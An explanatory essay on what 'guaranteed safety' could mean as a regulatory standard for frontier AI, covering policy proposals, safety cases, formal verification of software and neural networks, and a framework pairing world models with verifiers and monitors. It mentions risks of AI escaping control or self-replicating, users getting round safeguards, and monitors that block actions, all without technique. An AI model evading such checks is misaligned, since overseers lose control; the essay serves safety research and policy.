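# "Guaranteed safety" as a regulatory standard for AI: what proof, assurance and evidence can support

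## What the phrase "guaranteed safety" leaves unsaid

Some politicians, campaigners and researchers want "guaranteed safety" to be the standard for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A developer would have to guarantee, prove or show that a system is safe before building it, or at least before releasing it. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They run chatbots, and also write software and operate computers with little supervision. Supporters of the standard worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape its developer's control.

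Engineers and regulators have had decades to work out what safety standards mean for aircraft, medicines and lifts, but nobody has settled what "guaranteed safety" means for AI. Some researchers hold that it requires a mathematical proof. Others think a guarantee is unattainable and that the word misleads the public. Many people use "proof" loosely to mean strong evidence.

### What people have asked for

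Several well-known demands come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the first meeting, in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, fellow computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed and said that developers who can't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

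IDAIS got more specific in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. One prohibits an AI system from copying or improving itself without people's express approval and help, and another prohibits it from "unduly" increasing its own power. The statement makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross these lines, "such as through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

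That "or" joins standards of very different strength. An empirical evaluation is a finite set of tests. A quantitative guarantee presumably puts a number on the chance of failure, though the statement doesn't define the term. A proof allows no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold, and a proof about power-seeking would first need a mathematical definition of "unduly". When the group met in Venice in September 2024, it called for a different standard, under which national authorities would require "high-confidence safety cases" before developers deploy models above certain capability thresholds (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

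The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in ability, until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and kept controllable. The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised the statement, and the signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025). But scientists could agree that a system is safe and be wrong, or keep disagreeing about one that is in fact safe. The statement also leaves open which scientists count and how many dissenters would be too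 many.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a regulator to decide, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out on 10 June 2026, the same day as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei argues that a frontier model should not be released unless it meets "high standards of safety". A few lines later, he words the test differently. The government could block a model if an outside assessment finds that it presents "unacceptable risks" in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

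These two tests give different answers in the case that matters most, when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. The first test blocks the model because it hasn't met a high standard, but the second lets it through because nobody has found its risks unacceptable.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence outright, even if a developer could show that a system was safe. They introduced it in September 2026, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Other advanced AI would have to wait until a new federal agency had rules and review processes "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment", as Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They do not specify there how much certainty "ensure" requires.

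Demands from the end of 2026 are no more uniform. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards to "help ensure" human control, which is much weaker than ensuring it. The same day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though the right choices could make them "very small". Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* proposed requiring independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and banning the most dangerous ones. A testing requirement does not require any level of safety unless it sets a pass mark. Even the word "proof" means different things to different writers. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong uses it to mean capability tests, evidence before deployment and independent checks, not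 mathematical proof.

### What a testable claim has to state

A safety claim is testable if somebody could find out that it is false. For that it has to settle eight things.

1. The system and version. For an AI model this includes its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it, since a change to any of them can change what the model does.
2. The harm. A death, a bank's losses and an insulting answer are different failures, and evidence about one may be worthless for another.
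3. The operating domain, meaning the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the claim covers.
4. The permitted failure probability: the chance that the defined failure occurs per use, per hour or per year.
5. The confidence, or how strongly the evidence supports the claim.
6. The period of validity, which may end on a date, at the next inspection or with the next change to the system.
7. The judge, who decides whether the evidence is good enough.
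8. The burden of proof, the rule on who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

A small passenger lift in a British office block is a useful comparison. The middle column draws on the European lift standard EN 81-20 and British regulations for lifting equipment.

| What the claim must state | An office lift | "This AI model is guaranteed safe" |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | This lift, with its serial number and its record of repairs | A product name, perhaps; no version, tools or filters |
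| Harm | The car falls, moves off with its doors open, or crushes someone | Blank |
| Operating domain | Up to eight people or 630 kg, between these floors | Blank |
| Permitted failure probability | For the most critical electronic safety functions, under one dangerous failure in ten million hours; for ropes, a strength margin of at least twelve | Blank, or zero on a literal reading |
| Confidence | No percentage; calculation, tests of components, inspection and long experience with similar lifts | Blank, or total on a literal reading |
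| Period of validity | Six months, until the next thorough examination, or less after a major change | Blank |
| Judge | The installer and an approved body before the lift opens; a "competent person" at each later examination | Blank |
| Burden of proof | The owner, who may not run the lift for passengers without a current examination | Blank |

Nobody quotes one overall probability that the lift will kill someone, and the rules for the ropes use a margin of strength instead. An inspector can still check each line in the lift column, but the sentence about the AI model gives an inspector almost nothing to start from. Read literally, that sentence would also promise zero risk and complete certainty, which no lift engineer offers.

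Some AI proposals fill in a few lines of the table. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that defines the harm as more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage, and leaves the decision to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The report gives no figure for how likely the harm must be. The table's last line can also depend on an administrative detail such as a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate models before release, but developers can ship if it doesn't finish in time. An unfinished evaluation then favours the developer, and models can go out unexamined because the agency is short of staff.

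### Verification, confidence, guarantees and warranties

Everyday talk about safety often doesn't distinguish verification from validation, as engineers do. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, while validation checks that the specification captures what people need. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows this division, with one section on defining a system's purpose and another on assessing whether the system works as specified.

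A system can pass the first check and fail the second. European lift standards long had no specific requirement to stop a car from drifting away from a landing with its doors open, and an amendment in 2009 added one. Before that, a lift could meet every line of the standard and still trap a passenger in this way. Better verification would not have helped, because the fault lay in what the standard left out. (In writing about international agreements, "verification" often has another meaning, that outsiders check whether a company or a country has kept its word.)

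Failure probability and confidence are also easy to confuse, partly because both can appear as percentages. Failure probability is part of the claim about the system, while confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports that claim. Suppose a developer runs a system a thousand times without a failure and announces that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. A system that fails independently with probability 0.001 on each use would still pass this test about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). The announcement may be true, but this test alone doesn't justify high confidence in it.

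Doubt about a safety analysis can outweigh the low failure probability it calculates. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per use, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall risk per use is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so further design work to get from one in a billion to one in ten billion would barely reduce it.

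The word "guarantee" has at least two meanings. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a described system satisfies a stated property, given listed assumptions. Researchers in the "guaranteed safe AI" programme use the word in roughly this sense, and hope to extend such proofs to a system's effects on the world. A correct proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that no tester would have thought of, but it does not show that the assumptions are true. If a proof about a lift's controller assumes that the door sensor works, the proof no longer applies when the sensor sticks.

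A safety case can draw on test results, operating records, expert opinion and formal guarantees, and it ends in a judgment that the whole is good enough, so it isn't all-or-nothing. That makes it usable for systems about which nobody can prove much. But reasonable people can disagree about the same safety case, so it matters a great deal who judges it.

When people say that a product is "guaranteed", they usually have a warranty that promises repair, replacement or money if the product fails. A manufacturer can offer one on a product that fails quite often, as long as the price covers the claims. Liability and insurance may give an AI developer good reasons to be careful, but a promise to pay is not a claim about how safe the model is. It is also worth little for the harms that people fear most from frontier models, because the losses could exceed any company's assets and many of the people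 with a claim could be dead.

### Why the lines are hard to fill in for frontier models

The difficulty starts with the specification. Engineers write the rules that a lift controller follows, but a frontier model learns its behaviour from very large amounts of data, and no design document sets out what it will do with each input. It is also hard to write down what the model ought to do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of US researchers that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, found no single concise definition of safety among the participants. They agreed that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. They also noted that formal verification is hard to scale up and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these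 usually have no mathematical form. The requirement that a model not help anyone build a weapon is one such property.

The operating domain is also hard to define. A lift has a load limit and a fixed set of floors, but people use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered. The workshop report advises designers to assume that users will make mistakes, game the system and use it in unintended ways. Some will attack it with prompts written to get around its safeguards. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests reveals little about how the model will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying until something works and then shares the method. The participants noted that research on these attacks still relies on hand-crafted prompts, so a model can do well against known prompts and still be vulnerable to new ones.

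The phrase also leaves out how long a guarantee would remain valid. Amodei writes that in about four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Evidence that one version could not carry out a serious cyberattack is weak evidence about its successor, and may not even hold for the same version once someone connects it to better tools. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Even that wait would be shorter than the interval between examinations of an office lift.

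## Mathematical proof about software and neural networks

Engineers wrote formal guarantees for ordinary software long before anyone wanted them for AI, and other researchers have since looked for faults in the results. That record is a good guide to what a proof is worth in practice. Proving properties of neural networks is a newer and much harder problem.

### How a machine-checked proof works

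A program meant to return the larger of two numbers, a and b, can return a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. Proving that this program is correct requires a specification, which could be that the result is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. It also requires a formal model of the program, a description in mathematical logic of what it does with any input. The proof has two cases, which together cover every pair of numbers. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which meets the specification. Otherwise b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which also meets the specification.

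A proof about a large program has too many steps for people to check reliably, so engineers write it in a formal language and a program called a proof assistant checks each step against fixed rules of logic. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains how engineers do this for an operating system. They model the system as an abstract machine that moves from one state to the next, then prove, for example, that the machine never performs an illegal memory operation or falls into an endless loop.

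The program that makes the final check of a proof can be small enough for experts to inspect closely. It doesn't matter who or what found the proof, because a wrong step fails the check. People still have to make sure that the formal model matches the real program and that the specification describes what they want.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. The first kernel to be verified directly, called Kit, had only about 300 lines of machine language, according to the same survey. The best-known example today is seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of lower-level assembly code. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe how they proved the kernel correct.

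The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel should do, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. They proved that every step the C code can take has a matching step in the executable specification, and that every step of the executable specification has a matching step in the abstract one. The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification doesn't allow.

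As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every request to it finishes. The proof also covers attacks by other software on the computer, because Klein and colleagues modelled user programs as able to do anything within their own part of the machine.

The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team thought a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work then exposed another 144.

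The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. It also left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. For some processors, the project no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool checks its output, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Faults could still remain in the start-up code, the assembly code and the cache handling, which people review by hand. Not every proof applies to every version, so the project keeps a list of the configurations it has verified.

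New properties have also needed new proofs. The original theorem did not show that one program couldn't leak secrets to another through the kernel. To prove that, engineers had to change how the kernel schedules programs and restrict how it handles interrupts. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), this took another 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months.

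Klein and colleagues admit that a proof like theirs can't show that the specification describes what users expect. They write that a cynic might say the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is easier to get right because it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. This argument seems fair for a kernel, but it depends on the specification being much simpler than the system.

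### Where the faults were

In 2011, compiler researchers reported on three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If two versions disagreed, at least one compiler had a bug. The researchers reported 325 bugs and found some in all 11 compilers they tested.

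One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. The researchers found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because its formal model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number, but another tool caught the oversized numbers before they did any damage. The researchers also found a few crashes. They found no bugs in the part of CompCert that rearranges code to make it run faster, although they found bugs there in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its newest version produce wrong code.

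Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, one system's server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces, because the code could only handle requests that arrived whole. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program. The other two were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof did not cover that property.

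The team spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols that the engineers had proved correct. They found none, although mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial software. In both studies, however, proof worked very well where engineers applied it, and most of the faults were in the assumptions it relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for those assumptions, and it catches 13 of the 16 bugs. A regulator who accepts a formal guarantee would be wise to ask for similar tests.

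### Proving a bound on a small neural network

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by learned values called parameters, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, usually over many layers. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The parameters describe exactly what the network computes, so a formal model is easy to obtain, but it is hard to specify the required behavior and to prove that the network meets that specification.

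*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the verification problem. Someone chooses a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that none of those inputs produces an unsafe output.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose that any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a range for each step. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x1 − x2) lies between 0 and 1. The other term has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the network is safe. To reach 2, x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2 at the same time. Interval bounds do not rule this out because they treat the two terms separately.

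Splitting the problem into cases restores it. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second term is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first term is zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the network is safe. No tighter bound is possible, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier may have to check, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. A verifier can skip the many combinations that are impossible, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. Most verifiers for large networks are therefore sound but incomplete. If such a verifier has no bugs, every property it reports as true is true, but it will sometimes fail to prove a true property.

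The best tools use an approach in between. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Substituting x1 − x2 for z in the first term and x2 − x1 in the second gives two bounds. When they are added, the x1 and x2 terms cancel, which proves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Such straight-line bounds are rarely so exact in a deep network, so the tools apply them first and then split only the cases the bounds don't settle. This method is called branch and bound.

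### Aircraft, images and the limits of current tools

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied this kind of verification to a realistic safety problem. They studied 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property to be proved is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

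These networks are still part of an annual competition for verifiers, now with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The competition has grown since the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. These are some of the networks in the 2026 round:

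| Network | Parameters | What a tool must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten fixed rules |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted power flows and voltages stay close to their limits or within them |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
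| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when small changes affect anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Most of the image problems each concern one picture and very small changes to it, so a proof that the picture keeps its label does not extend to other pictures.

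The two transformers are the networks closest in design to a chatbot. To make verification possible, the organisers of that test used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The transformers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger transformer.

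Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but makes it less accurate. One of the competition's newer tests uses six image classifiers trained this way. The best of them labels about 85% of a standard set of small images correctly, but a verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for only 60%. The verifier had reached no answer after 1,000 seconds on 14% of the images.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, nobody may notice unless another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers.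 Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that separate software can check, as the seL4 proof does, but the competition doesn't require this yet.

### Compact proofs about transformers

Proofs about small changes to one input can't show how well a model performs overall. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove overall performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million, so they could run each model on all of them. This exhaustive check is a valid proof, and it gave an average accuracy of 99.92% across the models. But it soon becomes impossible for longer lists or larger ranges of numbers.

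The researchers then looked inside the model to see how it solves the task. The attention it gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in value, and it copies the number that gets the most attention. Knowing this, the researchers only had to consider lists of at most three different numbers and could work out a worst case for the rest. The resulting proof took about four million times less computation and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95%.

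Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that cut the computation by about another factor of 16 guaranteed only 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing. This is because any explanation of a trained network leaves something out, and researchers have to assume in a proof that the unexplained parts behave in the worst possible way. Those worst cases add up as they pass through the model, even if the actual errors are tiny. This problem arose with only one layer, and large models have many.

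Later work has extended the method to harder toy problems. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful bounds for models that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. The main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

Some researchers have applied proof to real language models by proving much more limited properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, for five sample inputs and small changes around them. These bounds apply to a step inside the model and do not limit what it can write. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that most existing guarantees for today's large models do not cover the model's own worst-case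 behaviour. They may instead cover a filter around the model, a statistical sample of prompts, or a monitor that blocks certain actions. A guarantee about a filter or monitor could still be useful, but a regulator should know that it covers only that component.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has such a property.

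To see why, suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program ever deletes a certain file. For any program P that doesn't delete the file itself, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if P stops. The procedure would therefore determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

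Rice's theorem does not rule out proving something about one particular program, as the seL4 team did, or building verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". It also does not apply to a single pass through a neural network with a fixed input size, because the network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, which someone could in principle test one by one. An AI system that runs in a loop, with tools and plenty of memory, is more like a general program, but the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about that one system either.

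The number of possible inputs limits what can be proved about language models in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can run the model but not inspect it may have to try every prompt, because any prompt it skips could be one that fails. A feasible proof therefore has to use the model's internal structure, or a set of inputs that a compact rule can describe.

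### Why "never helps build a weapon" has no formal specification

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of deciding what to prove. Unsafe outputs are easy to define for the aircraft networks because each network can give only five pieces of advice. For a language model, somebody would have to define the set of all texts that help a person build a weapon. There is no agreed definition of that set, and there are good reasons to doubt that the text alone could determine whether it belongs there.

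Whether a text helps depends on who reads it. Instructions for growing bacteria might be routine for a vaccine researcher, useless to someone without a laboratory, and the only information a third person still needed. It also depends on whether the text is correct, so the specification would need a good deal of chemistry and biology. Someone could also ask twenty questions, each with a harmless answer, and combine the answers. To rule that out, a specification would have to cover whole conversations, and perhaps several users and models.

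Developers can replace the property with one that is easier to define. They could prove that a model never writes any phrase from a list of dangerous terms, but the model could still describe a dangerous method in other words, and the list might also block ordinary textbook material. They could also prove that the model never produces text that a second AI model, trained to recognise dangerous material, would flag. This property is precise, and a proof of it would be worth something, but it would only show that the second model doesn't flag the first model's output, and the second model makes mistakes.

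The sentence classifiers in the verification competition show how this works on a small scale. One network recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and another deals with medical questions. Researchers reword each sentence in several ways, and a language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers draw a box around these points, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers infinitely many points, more than any test could check. But a new rewording might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

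*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its proofs cover calculations on a language model's output, such as how much of a set of claims the evidence supports. If the model misread the evidence, the calculation is still correct but the conclusion may be wrong. Extending these proofs from text to actual harm would require a mathematical description of people, laboratories and everything else the text could affect. The British research agency ARIA hoped to make roughly this possible with its Safeguarded AI programme.

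### Proofs and verified code written by AI

Proofs may take much less human effort if AI systems can write them. The task suits AI systems well because an error in a proof does no harm if a reliable checker rejects the proof.

*ConVer* (2026) tested language models on a central part of this work, writing "contracts" for parts of a program, which state what must be true before each part runs and what will be true afterwards. An automatic tool then tried to verify the program using these contracts. On 11 difficult programs from a set called VerifyThis, the system succeeded on seven with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on six with each of two other models. The researchers had also reached seven by setting the system up by hand. On another set of 24 programs, the tool alone verified 42%, and 62% with contracts from the best model.

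These are small sets of programs, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do. All three models failed on the same four programs, which needed complicated conditions linking several parts of the code. Such conditions also took up much of the human effort on seL4, where the team had to prove more than 150.

AI can also write verifiers. One called Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, but nobody has proved that it is correct. The lack of such a proof matters more as AI systems take over the search for proofs, because a system that makes thousands of attempts could find a "proof" that passes only because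 the checker has a flaw like the ones Fonseca's team found.

Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof is easy. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Most programmers would spot that omission because they know what sorting means. A similar omission would be much harder to spot in a specification of what a frontier model may tell its users. If the AI system also writes the specification, somebody still has to read it and decide whether it describes what people need, which a proof checker can't do.

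## Proof about an AI system's effects on the world

A proof about software normally ends at the software's output. The seL4 team could ignore what people do with their computers, because a kernel crash is a failure no matter who is using the machine. A proof that an AI system won't injure anyone has to cover what happens after the output, so somebody must first describe mathematically how outputs lead to injuries.

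In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues proposed a framework for such proofs, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do great damage. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, they point out, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to follow the example of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

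### Specification, world model and verifier

The framework combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to determine whether the system meets the specification, and it produces a certificate that others can check.

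Call the rule by which the AI system picks its actions π, and the world model m. The specification assigns each such pair a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. The system passes if the number falls within a permitted range. If the number is the probability of a defined harm, the conclusion has this form:

P(harm, according to m, if the system follows π) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose by collective deliberation. The bound is only as reliable as the world model m, so their definition requires m to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to overstate what could happen rather than understate it.

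A verifier can treat the AI system as a black box and check each proposed action before it takes effect. Checking one plan is often easier than proving that a planner with billions of parameters never produces a bad one. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of verifying large networks, but it requires a trustworthy world model.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another.

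| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contains hidden assumptions about the world | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models that a machine learned, checked against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
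| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Test templates with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
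| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely trouble |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

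Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition is looser, because it also admits "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Such guarantees would be of little use to a regulator who has to decide by a set date.

### A controller for a power grid

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose intended applications include balancing an energy grid. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), by the programme's director, Nora Ammann, describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Real grid models have many variables, but a toy model with one variable is enough to show what a certificate would contain.

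Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency should normally stay within 0.5 Hz of that. Let x be the deviation at a given second. The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The world model is

next x = x + u + w

where u is the controller's correction and w is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand, which can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Suppose that the controller is a neural network trained to cancel half of the deviation, so that u should be −x/2. A verifier for neural networks might prove that its output is never more than 0.1 away from this target for any x in the permitted range. The next deviation then has a limit:

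|next x| ≤ |x|/2 + 0.1 + 0.1 ≤ 0.45

If the frequency is within its limits now, it will be within them a second later, and the same argument applies to every later second. The certificate consists of the safe range and the two bounds of 0.1. For more complicated systems, Ammann hopes that AI can find "barrier functions", which mark a boundary that the system cannot cross.

Most of the engineering work goes into justifying the limit on w, which requires modelling how far demand can jump, what happens when the largest power station fails, and how weather affects wind and solar power. A realistic model would also include measurement errors and delays. The model doesn't have to predict when any household will boil a kettle, because the proof covers every pattern of demand within the range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general the same way, by listing a set of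 things that people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

In words, the certificate would read, "If the frequency starts within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and no disturbance exceeds 0.1 Hz in a second, it stays within 0.5 Hz." It does not guarantee that disturbances will stay within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps, a year has about 31.5 million steps. If the chance of error at each step is one in a billion, the guarantee for a year is about 97%. If it is one in a hundred million, the guarantee falls to about 73%, although the proof is identical. It would be hard to show from experience that either figure is right.

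The monitor detects when reality departs from the model, for example when a disturbance exceeds 0.1 Hz. Operators can't simply switch off a grid's controller, so the backup has to take over. The proof therefore also has to cover the handover, including that the monitor reacts early enough for the backup to restore the frequency.

### When nobody knows the right world model

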